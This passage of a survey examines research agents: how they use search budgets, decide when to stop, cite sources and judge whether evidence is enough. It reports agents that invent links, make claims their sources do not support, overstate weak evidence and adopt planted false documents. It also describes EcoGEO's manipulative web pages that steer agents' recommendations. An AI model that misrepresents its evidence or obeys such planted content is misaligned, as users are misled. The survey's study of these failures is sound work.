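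F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match those of a reference answer, with 100 as a perfect match. The test used only 100 questions, and each score has a margin of error of more than 8 points, so it doesn't show that Qwen's answers were better, only that Llama used 27 times as much of its budget for no visible benefit. Wu and colleagues say Llama often treated its budget as something to use up. When they raised the budget to 30 units on a set of medical questions, Llama's average use rose from 18.39 to 27.01 units and its score fell from 60 to 56, a drop within the margin of error.

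On the medical questions, Qwen retrieved only 1.3 passages on average but used about 4 budget units on each, so it was choosing almost entirely from the tier that required the most units, which included medical textbooks. On questions that required combining facts from several sources, it scored 30.34, compared with 40.90 for the best fixed rule.

Developers can train an agent to save money. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) gives an agent a bonus for leaving budget unspent, but only if its answer is correct. This stops the agent from earning the bonus by giving up early. But an agent that quickly recognizes an unanswerable question also earns no bonus, unless the trainer counts abstaining as correct.

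### Searching for answers that don't exist

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested how search affects models' answers to unanswerable questions. They collected 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions were about the future or an unsolved problem, some rested on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and others lacked necessary details ("What is the capital of Georgia?", where Georgia could be the country or the American state). Nine models answered the questions without a search tool and then with up to ten Wikipedia searches.

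On average, searching raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. The share of unanswerable questions on which the models correctly abstained fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. The paper's headline figures, a 24.0% gain and a 12.8% loss, are relative changes, not percentage points.

The average loss is also concentrated in one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell from an average of 52.7% to 50.2%, and one of them improved slightly. (The published average without search is 54.7%, slightly above the 53.6% mean of the nine models' scores.) For most of these models, searching helped a lot with answerable questions and hurt slightly on the others.

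More searching made the trade-off worse. Xie and colleagues raised the limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 searches to 19. Its accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving at around seven, while its abstention kept getting worse. They also calculated the cost of each correct response, counting a correct abstention as correct:

tokens per correct response = Σ (g + 0.25x + 500s) / number of correct responses

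where g is the number of tokens the model wrote, x the number it read and s the number of searches. This cost rose throughout. For a version of o4-mini built for deep research it reached 38,900, more than 220 times the figure for GPT-4o-mini without search.

The likely reason is that people seldom publish a page to say that something is unknown. Only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer. Models abstained 89% to 99% of the time when all the retrieved documents indicated this, and 16% to 20% of the time when all of them seemed to support some answer. The documents may not explain the whole difference, because questions for which search returns clear statements that there is no answer may be easier to recognize as unanswerable anyway.

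Adding a few examples of good abstention to the prompt raised the abstention rate of six models from 50.2% to 63.4%, and lowered their accuracy on answerable questions from 71.4% to 69.6%. The models are older and the questions came from existing tests, so the figures may not apply to current research agents. But they suggest that a good instruction about when to abstain can easily improve abstention more than searching harms it.

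### Does more reading mean more warrant?

More reading adds to the evidence, but it doesn't necessarily add support for the claim an agent hoped to make. Suppose the evidence gives an 80% chance that the supplier deletes its backups on time, and the backup log would settle the matter. After reading the log, the agent has an 80% chance of being certain that the claim is true and a 20% chance of being certain that it's false. Its expected confidence in the claim is

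0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

which is what it was before. The agent can't expect the log to favor the supplier, but it can expect to learn which claim to make. That is worth paying for, even if the result is a flat statement that the supplier fails the standard.

This reasoning assumes that the agent knows how far to trust what it reads. *EcoGEO* (2026) built groups of web pages designed to make search agents recommend a chosen item. When an agent using GPT-5.1 could make three searches and open three pages, it recommended the item in 51.6% of cases on one set of tasks and 55.4% on another. With seven searches and seven pages, the figures rose to 68.8% and 76.9%. The agent had read more, but if many of its pages came from the same interested party, their agreement added little support for the recommendation.

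A larger budget raises the warrant limit only if the agent uses it to read something relevant and trustworthy that it hasn't yet considered. In the supplier example, the agent could use a fifth read to open the backup log and settle the claim about backups. It could use a sixth to open the backup vendor's contract, which would probably add little. It could use a seventh to open the training record, which would reveal the failed test that the analyst isn't supposed to know about. An eighth would add nothing, because the agent has no permission to read anything else.

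## Do agents stop searching when the evidence runs out?

An agent can have budget left but nothing useful to read. Its search tool may have broken, it may not be allowed to open the documents it needs, or nobody may ever have published the answer. The agent then has to decide when further searching is pointless, usually without knowing which of these has happened.

### How many useless results are enough?

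One useless result proves little, because the agent may have worded its query badly or the source may recover. A long run of them proves more. Suppose that 10% of sources have failed, that a failed source returns a useless result 99% of the time, and that a working one does so 40% of the time. After k useless results in a row,

odds that the source has failed = (0.10 / 0.90) × (0.99 / 0.40)^k

The probability of failure is 22% after one useless result, 63% after three in a row and 91% after five. A useful result at that point would lower it to about 15%. The agent should therefore count useless results since the last useful one, not the total since the task began.

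This calculation assumes that the results are independent. If the agent keeps rewording the same mistaken query, even a working source will keep returning useless results, so a run of them is much weaker evidence that the source isn't working.

The statistician Abraham Wald studied decisions of this kind in the 1940s. In his sequential tests, an observer keeps collecting data until the evidence passes a threshold that depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If an agent leaves a source after one useless result, it misses whatever the source would have supplied after recovering, but if it never leaves, it uses its whole budget on sources that are not going to recover.

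Unlike useless search results, one explicit "access denied" from the enforcement point is enough to establish that the agent can't get a document unless somebody changes the permissions. But if the search engine silently removes barred documents, the agent never sees a refusal and has only the useless results to judge by.

### The failing-source experiment

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, tested how well agents make this decision. Each of their 300 main questions had its own collection of ten Wikipedia paragraphs, two of which contained the facts needed to answer it. The agent could take up to eight actions, choosing each time to search the collection, look up a keyword in the current article, or submit an answer. To make the source fail, the researchers replaced its results with paragraphs from other questions. In some runs the source failed throughout.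 In others it recovered after one, two or three results, broke down at the third result, or worked normally.

After each result, the researchers copied the conversation, asked the model in the copy whether the latest result was useful or useless, and discarded the reply. The agent never saw the question, so the question couldn't affect what the agent did next.

Most of the agents accurately judged whether search results were useful. Those whose judgments the researchers recorded called a failing source's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. When they first saw a paragraph containing a needed fact, four of five models called it useful 77% to 98% of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B did so 57% of the time.

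But most of the agents carried on searching anyway. The table covers the source that failed throughout:

| Agent | Questions with five useless judgments in a row | Questions the agent then answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 122 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 282 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 292 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 284 | 19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 284 | 1 |
| Search-R1 | 165 | 29 |

On the rest, the agents nearly always searched until they ran out of actions. The seventh agent, Claude Sonnet 5, did better, though the researchers tested it on only 100 questions. It ran out of actions on 29 of the 65 questions where, in a separate run, it had judged results useless five times. Search-R1, which developers had trained to search, also judged 89% of a working source's results useless, so its judgments mean little.

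Zhang and colleagues checked whether the agents recognized that the results were useless but expected the source to recover. They asked three of the smaller models to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favored answering, and Qwen2.5-7B at 267 of 2,443.

### Comparing equally long histories

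An agent that answers more often after five useless results than after one may be responding to the results, or it may simply be running out of time. To separate the two, the researchers compared histories of the same length. In one group, the agent had called every result useless. In the other, it had called the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. Their measure is

Δ = P(answers | every result useless) − P(answers | latest useless, an earlier one useful)

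where both probabilities refer to the same step. An agent that always answers at its sixth action treats both histories alike and scores zero. One that counts the current run of useless results scores above zero.

| Model | Δ with no guidance | Δ when told the budget | Δ when told a stopping rule | Δ when software enforced the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.11 | −0.18 | −0.31 | +0.33 |
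| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.02 | −0.10 | +0.09 | +0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.06 | −0.20 | −0.18 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.07 | 0.00 | +0.08 | +0.33 |

An agent that has already found something useful may have good reason to answer, so a negative score isn't necessarily a fault. In a separate analysis that allowed for this, each further useless result lowered the three smaller models' chance of answering by only 1 to 2 percentage points, so they still weren't responding to the run of useless results. The main results held up on 300 new questions.

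### What instructions changed

The original prompt didn't mention the eight-action limit or say that an unanswered question would count as wrong, so agents had some reason to keep searching. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried giving them more information.

Telling the models their budget and showing them a counter of remaining actions did make the smaller ones answer, but mostly at the last moment. On the source that failed throughout, 51% to 79% of their answers came on the eighth and final action. When the researchers doubled the budget, the typical answer moved to the sixteenth action, and the agents made about twice as many tool calls without being right more often. An operator who gives such an agent a larger budget may just get more useless tool calls.

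Permission to answer from memory made Qwen3-8B answer too soon. When the source would recover after three failures, the model answered before seeing any real result on 55% of questions. Telling the models to stop after five useless results in a row worked only partly for two of the four open models and not at all for the other two. Showing the smaller models a running count of the results they had judged useless, and asking them to weigh continuing against answering, didn't make them use the count to decide when to stop.

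Claude Haiku 4.5 responded strongly when the prompt offered one point for a correct answer and deducted 0.05 points per call. It then answered almost every question and was right more often than when software enforced the stopping rule. But its decision to stop still didn't depend on whether the results had been useful.

### Enforcing the rule

In the enforced version, the harness counts the agent's "useless" judgments. After five in a row, it removes the search and lookup tools for one turn and tells the agent to answer. Δ has to rise under this rule because the rule makes stopping depend on the run. The gain in correct answers is more informative. Averaged over the six kinds of run, the success rates of Haiku and the four open models rose by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points. Most models still answered at about the sixth action when the budget doubled.

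The rule worked about as well with a simple program that called a result useless when it shared few words with the question as it did with the models' own judgments. The harness can also extract the judgment from the agent's written reasoning, which avoids an extra question after every result. For three of the four open models, this gave almost the same success.

The threshold of five suits a source that recovers within three results or not at all. When the source recovered after five failures, the rule cut Qwen3-8B's success from 41.0% to 19.7%, because the agent stopped just before the source started working. Operators would have to set the threshold using records of how their own sources fail.

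Unrelated paragraphs are also easier to recognize as useless than most real failures, such as an out-of-date page on the right subject. When the paragraphs were on topic but unhelpful, the four open models called 84% to 97% of the results useless. After five such judgments in a row, they answered on 2% to 23% of questions, so they still usually didn't act on their own judgments. The experiment didn't include the strongest current models, and Sonnet 5's better performance suggests they may stop more sensibly.

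### Right answers without evidence

The enforced rule raised Haiku's success on the failing source from 0% to 38%. In one case, Haiku had labeled every result irrelevant but recalled at its sixth step that someone named Barlow was in a band. It answered correctly with the rule, but without it kept searching until its budget ran out.

Of the 284 questions the rule made Haiku answer, it got 114 right and 170 wrong. Every result it had retrieved came from another question's collection, so it had almost nothing to cite for these answers, and a user would have no way to tell which were right.

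As in most of the budget experiments, a wrong answer scores the same as no answer. If the penalty for a wrong answer were more than about two-thirds of the credit for a right one, Haiku would have scored higher by declining all 284 questions. The three smaller models were right only 15% to 17% of the time when made to answer after five useless results, so even a small penalty would have made guessing score worse than declining.

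A second test shows how much the scoring matters. The researchers gave the same smaller models factual claims to mark as supported or refuted, where a random guess is right half the time. The enforced rule raised average success by 13 to 20 percentage points, compared with 3 to 6 on the original questions. With the source that failed throughout, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 0.7% to 61.0%. That source supplied no evidence, so the gain came from the model giving a verdict at all.

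If warrant is the standard, the enforced rule fixes one fault but introduces another. It made Haiku stop searching at a sensible point, but Haiku then made 284 claims with almost no support. Without the rule, Haiku wasted its remaining actions and usually never answered, so it made almost no unsupported claims. Running out of actions isn't proper abstention, since the user gets no explanation, but it does less harm than a confident wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues themselves caution that answering from memory isn't automatically safe, because a model's memory can be out of date or wrong.

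Deciding to leave a source can be separate from deciding to answer. In another version of the experiment, the agent had a slower backup search that always worked. When the main search failed throughout, Qwen3-32B switched to the backup by its fourth action on 95% of questions, but Llama-3.1-8B did so on only 17%. Disabling the main search after five useless results raised Llama's success rate from 5.0% to 22.3%. A research agent's harness could use the same trigger to move the agent to another permitted source, or to have it abstain if there isn't one. The experiment didn't test abstention, and none of its prompts offered that option.

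### Stopping when every part has support

An agent should also stop when it has found what it needs. Roh and Han (2026), in *HALT*, describe a program that checks for this without changing the agent itself. It works in four steps:

1. Before the search, a model lists the claims that the answer will depend on.
2. After each round of searching, a small verifier model compares every claim with every new sentence and labels the pair as a match, a partial match or no match.
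3. The program keeps the best label that each claim has received so far.
4. When every claim has a match, the program stops the search.

In the supplier example, the list might contain four claims: the policy requires deletion within 30 days, the live database follows it, backups are gone within 90 days, and the supplier passed the independent test. After the agent's four reads, only the first two claims have matches, so HALT would let the search continue. An agent's confidence is a poorer guide, because it might be high enough for the agent to answer once those two are matched.

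Roh and Han tested HALT on three sets of questions that require combining several facts. Their smaller agent, with 3 billion parameters, used its full search budget on 78% to 88% of questions. They tried one list of claims from the datasets' annotations, which a deployed system wouldn't have, and another that a model wrote from the question alone.

| Question set | Searching saved with annotated claims | Searching saved with generated claims |
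|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 37% | 17% |
| HotpotQA | 45% | 18% |
| MuSiQue | 20% | 2% |

Accuracy changed little. With annotated claims, it rose from 18.4% to 19.9% on the first set and fell from 30.6% to 29.7% on the second. The savings are measured in rounds of searching. HALT processed more tokens in total because the verifier has to read everything the agent retrieves. On HotpotQA, it still cut the average time per question from 47 seconds to 31 with annotated claims and to 41 with generated ones.

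A larger agent, with 7 billion parameters, already stopped on its own, so HALT cut its searching by only 6% to 9%. This agent more often stopped too early. On 51% to 79% of questions, depending on the question set, it stopped before it had a match for every annotated claim. When Roh and Han made it continue on the HotpotQA questions where it had stopped early, its accuracy rose from 16.2% to 32.3%. Searching until the budget ran out gave 31.1%, so searching further after every claim had support didn't help. Generated claims worked nearly as well as annotated ones for this purpose. Preventing early stops looks like the more valuable use of HALT, at least for agents that don't habitually search too much.

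HALT depends heavily on the list of claims, which stays fixed once the search begins. If a model reads only the question about the supplier and doesn't know that the standard covers backups, it may leave backups off the list. HALT would then stop searching once every listed claim was supported, without having checked the essential claim about backups.

HALT also cannot detect missing evidence. The independent test report is barred, so the agent may never find a match for the fourth claim, and HALT would let it search until its budget ran out. Combining HALT with a rule that counts useless results could end that search sooner.

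In a test on all of Wikipedia, where the agent often failed to find the right pages, HALT stopped the search on 6.4% of HotpotQA questions, down from 67.6%. The agent was right on 39.1% of those it stopped on, compared with 10.9% overall. Roh and Han say that HALT "abstains" on the others, but they mean only that it doesn't stop the search, and the agent still answers when its search ends. An operator could withhold or weaken the answer when a claim has no match, although even full matches didn't guarantee a correct answer in this test.

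### When the budget is spent

Many systems require an agent to answer when it reaches its cap, even if the question is still open. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that explores several lines of search at once, while the same model scores the progress of each. Normally a line must score at least 8 out of 10 before the agent answers from it. If the agent runs out of tool calls or has only 20% of its tokens left, and it still has no answer, the software selects the most promising unfinished line and prompts the model with "You MUST ANSWER NOW".

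Li and colleagues say they force an answer to guarantee a valid output and prevent "catastrophic failure". An agent that uses its whole budget and returns nothing has failed its user, but a valid output in this system is an answer in the right format, and the forced answer has no minimum score. A score of 1 or 2 on the critic's scale means that the agent has almost no grounded support, but the software would take an answer from a line with that score if the others were no better. The published results combine forced answers with ordinary ones, so they don't show how often the forced ones were right.

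The paper also proves that, with a large enough budget, the agent will very probably reach the score needed to answer. The proof assumes that some line of search makes progress at every step. That assumption fails when the evidence is off limits or doesn't exist, which is when an agent most needs to be able to decline to answer.

*Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (Fang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more careful version of the same instruction. When the budget is nearly gone, the model must answer using only the evidence it has gathered, without speculating. If the evidence is partial, it should give the short answer with the most direct support. This discourages the guesses from memory that Haiku made, but the model still can't decline to answer. The answer must fit on one line, and the answer to a yes-or-no question must be exactly "yes" or "no". A model that had to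 say after four reads whether the supplier meets the standard couldn't obey both the ban on speculation and the required format.

The format makes sense for the tests Fang and colleagues used, because every question had a short reference answer and a run that exceeded its budget counted as failed. But a company checking a supplier could lose a lot by acting on an unsupported "yes".

In *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (Dong, Lin and Ding, 2026), the system can decline to answer. It turns each retrieved document into a short record with a summary, a confidence score and a label of supportive, contextual or irrelevant. It keeps the irrelevant records so that later searches can avoid repeating unproductive ones. After each round, the system checks whether the evidence is sufficient and, if it isn't, rewrites the query to address the gaps.

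At the limit of five or six rounds, the model judges whether the evidence can answer the question. It abstains when important parts of the question still lack support, most of the newly retrieved material is unhelpful, and successive rounds reach the same dead ends. Dong and colleagues designed this step to prevent speculative answers.

These conditions describe a stalled search and fit less well when the budget cuts off a search that was going well. The supplier agent's last reads included a useful contract list and deletion log, and it hadn't hit repeated dead ends. Taken literally, the conditions wouldn't require it to abstain, even though it had no evidence about backups or the independent test. Missing support for an essential part of the claim should be enough reason to abstain.

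Dong and colleagues also don't establish how well the final assessment works. They report how closely the answers matched reference answers, but not how often the system abstained or whether it was right to. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, models often failed to act on their own accurate judgments, even when a prompt asked them for an explicit decision. Dong and colleagues' final assessment might have the same weakness, because one model both labels the evidence and decides whether to answer.

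## How can a system tell whether its evidence supports a claim?

An agent that can decline to answer still has to judge whether its evidence is good enough. For a cited claim, this involves four separate checks. Suppose a report contains the sentence "It is established that drug X prevents migraines", with a link to a medical journal.

| Check | How the citation could fail |
|---|---|
| Does the page exist? | The agent made up the address |
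| Does it say what the report claims? | The article tests drug X against nausea |
| Is it reliable? | The journal prints anything for a fee |
| Is it enough for the claim? | The article describes a single trial |

These checks are listed from easiest to hardest to automate. Simple software can test a link, but judging whether one trial is enough requires some knowledge of the other trials.

### Links to pages that don't exist

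*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested about 23,000 links that ten commercial systems gave in answers to 100 research questions. Two of the systems were research agents and eight were models with a search tool. When a link failed, software looked for an old copy of the page in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. The link counted as out of date if there was a copy and as invented if there wasn't.

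Between 5.4% and 18.5% of each system's links failed, and 3.0% to 13.3% appeared to be invented. The research agents together invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the search models. This difference comes from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agent, which supplied almost three-quarters of the research agents' links and invented 13.3% of its own. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight search models. Rao and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, but the figures could also be too high, because a real page that the archive never saved would count as invented.

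Invented links are fairly easy to fix. In one study, three models answered 435 questions with a tool for testing links. The share of failed links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because a site blocked it or required payment. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected. An operator can avoid relying on the model by having the harness list every page the agent opens and reject any citation that isn't on the list.

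### Pages that don't say what the report claims

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write cited reports in response to 130 research questions. Software matched each sentence to its citation and fetched the page. A language model then judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. These are four of the results:

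| Model | Links that worked | Pages on topic | Claims with support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks on a few links and finds working pages about the right subject could easily trust these reports too much. The test may exaggerate the problem, though. When a passage had one citation at the end, the software treated that citation as the source for every uncited sentence before it, so it could count an agent's own comments as unsupported claims.

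When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their citations fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, although the cited pages were still on topic more than 92% of the time. They attribute the drop to information overload, but an agent that has read more may also make more detailed claims, which are harder to support. In either case, an operator who raises an agent's tool-call limit should check its citations again.

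*Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues at JPMorganChase, 2026) tested investment reports that four research agents wrote about 25 large American companies. The reports followed the structure professional analysts use. Language models extracted about 19 to 27 claims from each report and compared each claim with the page it cited.

| Agent | Supported | Not found in the cited page | Impossible to check |
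|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 86.0% | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| Perplexity | 75.6% | 18.5% | 5.9% |
| Gemini | 69.6% | 17.3% | 13.1% |
| Grok | 53.2% | 34.1% | 12.7% |

For three of the agents, 10% to 20% of claims did not appear on the cited page, and for Grok it was about a third. Other claims couldn't be checked because the cited page was inaccessible, was too general or kept changing. Readers can't use those citations either, and counting them raises the share of claims without usable support to between 14% and 47%. Every agent did worse on numbers than on descriptions, which is a serious fault in an investment report.

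OpenAI's agent did much better here than OpenAI's models did in the previous test. The two tests used different models and questions and divided the text into claims differently, so their percentages are more useful for comparing systems within a test than for estimating how often agents in general miscite.

### Where the errors enter

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), Hirsch, Wan and colleagues traced citation errors through three open-source research systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In each system, searchers extract or summarize web pages, researchers write notes from that material, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. The team ran the systems on 20 questions and compared sentences from each agent with what that agent had received. A language model did this in three steps:

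1. It looked for passages in the agent's input that supported the sentence. If they didn't fully support it, the agent had invented something.
2. It removed the passages that had no citations. If the rest no longer supported the sentence, the agent had relied on uncited material.
3. It compared the sentence's citations with those of the supporting passages, to find any that the agent had dropped.

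In AI-Q, only 3.8% of the snippets that searchers copied from single pages had a fault. The researchers' notes, which combined several sources, had faults in 70.8% of sampled sentences. Yet 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports were traced to the orchestrator. About 31% of the final errors were fabrications, and the rest were citation mistakes. The tracing method may attribute too many errors to the orchestrator, because it works backward from the finished report and stops at the first faulty step. If the researcher and the orchestrator both made a mistake, only the orchestrator's mistake is counted.

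Hirsch and colleagues found that simple changes increased the share of sentences with a supporting citation, among those that needed one. The share rose from 64.5% to 69.7% when the orchestrator received the original snippets instead of the researchers' notes, and to 69.6% when its prompt told it not to use uncited information. These gains are uncertain because each figure has a standard error of 3 to 4 points. The measurements also relied on automatic labels, which matched human labels on only 76% of 50 sentences.

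### Accurate citations of false pages

An agent can quote a page accurately and still mislead its user if the page is wrong. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote false but credible documents for 100 research tasks and added them to the material that agents could find. They tested Gemini Deep Research and two open-source research systems, each of the latter with three models. With one false document present, an average of 54.7% of reports adopted its conclusion, compared with none when it was absent.

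Five models with search tools had judged all of these documents misleading when asked to check them. Three of those models also powered the agents, so the agents could recognize the false documents but often didn't during a research task. Moving a document to the bottom of the search results made almost no difference. Telling the agent to verify important claims, or having a second agent check the finished report, reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

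The experiment used documents that were each designed to mislead an agent on a particular question, so it doesn't show how often agents are fooled on the ordinary web. It does show that a citation checker can approve a false report when the cited page makes the same false claim.

### From "one trial found" to "it is established"

Now suppose the migraine article is reliable. It describes a well-run trial in which 200 adults took drug X or a placebo for 12 weeks, and those on the drug had fewer migraines. Whether the trial supports a claim depends on how the claim is worded.

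| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| One trial found fewer migraines among adults who took drug X for 12 weeks | This article |
| Drug X probably reduces migraines in adults over 12 weeks | This article, and a reasonable search that found no good trial with a different result |
| It is established that drug X reduces migraines in adults | Several independent trials that mostly agree, and a search thorough enough to find any that failed |
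| Drug X reduces migraines in children | Trials in children |

An agent that has read the article can make the first claim. The third claim is about all the research on the drug, much of which the agent hasn't read, so a report of one trial can't support it, however good the trial was.

The scoring guide in *StatefulDiscovery* (2026) penalizes claims that overstate the evidence by turning an association into a cause, extending a result beyond what the researchers tested, or ignoring important negative results. Counting papers for and against a claim isn't enough to settle it. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) instructs its judging model that one high-quality paper can outweigh several weaker ones, and that the evidence is inconclusive if good papers really are split.

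Models tend to strengthen claims even when they stick to their sources. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B three-part questions with reference material that often covered only one or two parts. With no instruction on using the material, Claude made unsupported claims on 71% of the parts it didn't cover, and Llama on 90%. When one added sentence told the models to answer only from the material and to say when it didn't cover something, the rates fell to 0% for Claude and 6% for Llama.

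Most of the remaining errors changed the strength of a claim. According to the material, most programs require an English test score of 6.5, but a model answered that the required score was 6.5. The material also stated that many job sites prohibit bots, but when asked whether bots were allowed, a model answered "no".

Such errors are hard to detect. With Claude Haiku as the judge, the two models were found to have added something unsupported to 2% and 8% of the parts that the material did cover. With a stronger judge, the figures for the same answers were 17% and 19%. Mohammadi's labels agreed with the stronger judge on only 22 of 30 parts. This was a small pilot with one human labeller, but it suggests that automatic checks miss many overstatements.

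Newer models still overstate weak evidence. BGPT's *Can AI read science honestly?* (2026) tests whether models turn weak scientific evidence into strong claims. In November 2026, the best score was 75.2 out of 100, from GPT-6.2 Astra Pro. In *BLUFF-1000*, a test of seven models, systems often failed to soften their wording when the evidence got worse.

### Tests of whether the evidence is enough

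The simplest automatic test is an entailment check, which tests whether a sentence must be true if a given passage is true. The trial report entails "one trial found fewer migraines" but not "it is established". An entailment check assumes that the passage is accurate and includes the important context. It can fail if support for the claim is spread over several documents. Mohammadi also found that the checking model may fail to detect a missing "most" or "many".

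A checker that does well on one kind of error can do badly on another. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) built *SURE-RAG*, which decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. They tested it on evidence they had altered by removing a necessary fact or substituting something related but inadequate. It scored 0.91 out of 1, compared with 0.73 for GPT-4o. On a second test, which used errors models had made naturally, it scored 0.33, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4o.

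In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed having a strong model judge whether the retrieved material contains enough information to answer the question, rather than whether it supports a particular answer. The system can combine this judgment with the answering model's confidence to decide whether to abstain. According to *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), Joren and colleagues found that small models abstained or made mistakes even when the material was sufficient, while large models tended to answer even when it was insufficient.

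This test gives a single verdict on all the material, so it can miss a gap. If a question asks which of two companies is older and the pages give only one founding date, they may look sufficient because they are all on topic. *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (2026) instead lists the facts that an answer requires and checks that the pages supply each one. Like the HALT program described earlier, this method depends on having the right list.

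Conformal factuality, which Mohri and Hashimoto introduced in 2024, removes doubtful claims from an answer until the rest meet a chosen standard. Let α be the acceptable chance that an answer still contains an error. The method has five steps:

1. A model answers n sample questions, and software splits each answer into claims and gives each claim a confidence score.
2. People mark which claims are correct.
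3. For each answer, software finds the lowest cutoff score that would remove every incorrect claim.
4. It sorts these n cutoffs from lowest to highest and chooses the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. It removes every claim that doesn't score above this cutoff from future answers.

With 99 sample questions and an α of 10%, the software uses the 90th cutoff. A new answer then has at least a 90% chance of containing only correct claims. If the people in step 2 mark whether the cited source supports each claim, 90% is instead the minimum chance that the cited sources support every claim in the answer.

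The guarantee assumes that new questions come from the same mixture as the samples, so a cutoff based on questions about contracts may not work for medicine. It also holds only on average, so a system could meet the 90% standard by being right 99% of the time on easy questions and much less often on hard ones. If the confidence scores are poor, the method may have to delete most of the answer. Deleting a claim can also make the rest misleading, for example if the deleted sentence said that a trial had no placebo group.

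The information-budget gate in Chlon, Karim and Awada (2026), in *Predictable Compression Failures*, addresses another weakness, which is that a model's answer can change when it reads the same documents in a different order. The gate handles only questions with two possible outcomes, such as whether the evidence supports a claim. It shows the model the evidence in several orders, records the probability that the model gives each time, and calculates

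ISR = Δ / B

where B is the amount of information needed to raise the lowest of these probabilities to a target reliability. Δ is an estimate of the information available, which comes from comparing the model's probabilities with a reference probability. The system answers if the ratio is at least 1. Otherwise it abstains or looks for more evidence.

In a test on 528 items, the 95% confidence intervals were 0.0% to 0.7% for the rate of wrong answers and 20.6% to 27.9% for the rate of abstention. But the reference probability has to come from something like a database lookup, a human reviewer or a well-calibrated checking program. A research agent with an open question rarely has such a source, and if it did, it could often just use that source to decide. The method also assumes that document order doesn't matter, which is wrong for an email thread in which later messages correct earlier ones.

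None of these methods can determine whether a restricted document would change the answer, which is the subject of a later section. (The next section covers programs that block a conclusion until the agent has completed a fixed list of checks.)

### How well models recognize insufficient evidence

Zhang and Wu's Evidence Sufficiency Benchmark (2026) sorts evidence into five levels instead of calling it sufficient or insufficient. Mohammadi describes one level as partial evidence from which a model can still infer the answer. Zhang and Wu found that models answer too often when sources conflict. Their benchmark gives one score per question, so it can't show which parts of an answer are supported.

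Other tests show that systems have difficulty with conflicting evidence. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* cites a fact-checking competition in which no system scored above 0.1 on claims with conflicting or insufficient evidence.

Test results depend on how researchers create the insufficient evidence. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) points out that if researchers delete documents, a checker can score well by calling every small collection insufficient without reading it. Keeping the documents and changing the question avoids this problem, because the size of the collection no longer indicates the answer.

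Many recent models do well when a test explicitly lets them abstain. *EarthRecord* (2026) includes 12 questions that models can't answer from its satellite images and maps, and each model tried them three times. Ten models correctly reported insufficient evidence in at least 30 of the 36 attempts. But GPT-6 Astra also reported insufficient evidence in 38.8% of attempts at answerable recognition questions, mostly without looking at an image.

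### When is an answer worth the risk?

Even a good test leaves some doubt, so the agent needs a rule for how much doubt is acceptable. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points and abstaining earns 0. If the agent has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − k(1 − p)

This is above zero when p(1 + k) is greater than k. The agent should therefore answer only if

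p > k / (1 + k)

| Penalty for a wrong answer (k) | Answer only if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 19 | 95% |

With k = 3, one wrong answer cancels out three right ones, so answering raises the agent's expected score only if it is more than 75% sure. Most of the accuracy tests described earlier effectively set k to 0, which is why guessing raised scores on them.

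An agent can often make a weaker claim instead of abstaining completely. Suppose the supplier agent is 70% sure that the supplier meets the whole standard, and 98% sure that the live-database records fit it. The full claim is worth 1 point, the narrower one is worth 0.4, and k is 3:

- Full claim: 0.70 × 1 − 0.30 × 3 = −0.20
- Narrower claim: 0.98 × 0.4 − 0.02 × 3 = 0.33
- No claim: 0

The agent should make the narrower claim. The operator has to choose k and the value of each claim, because both depend on what the user will do with the answer.

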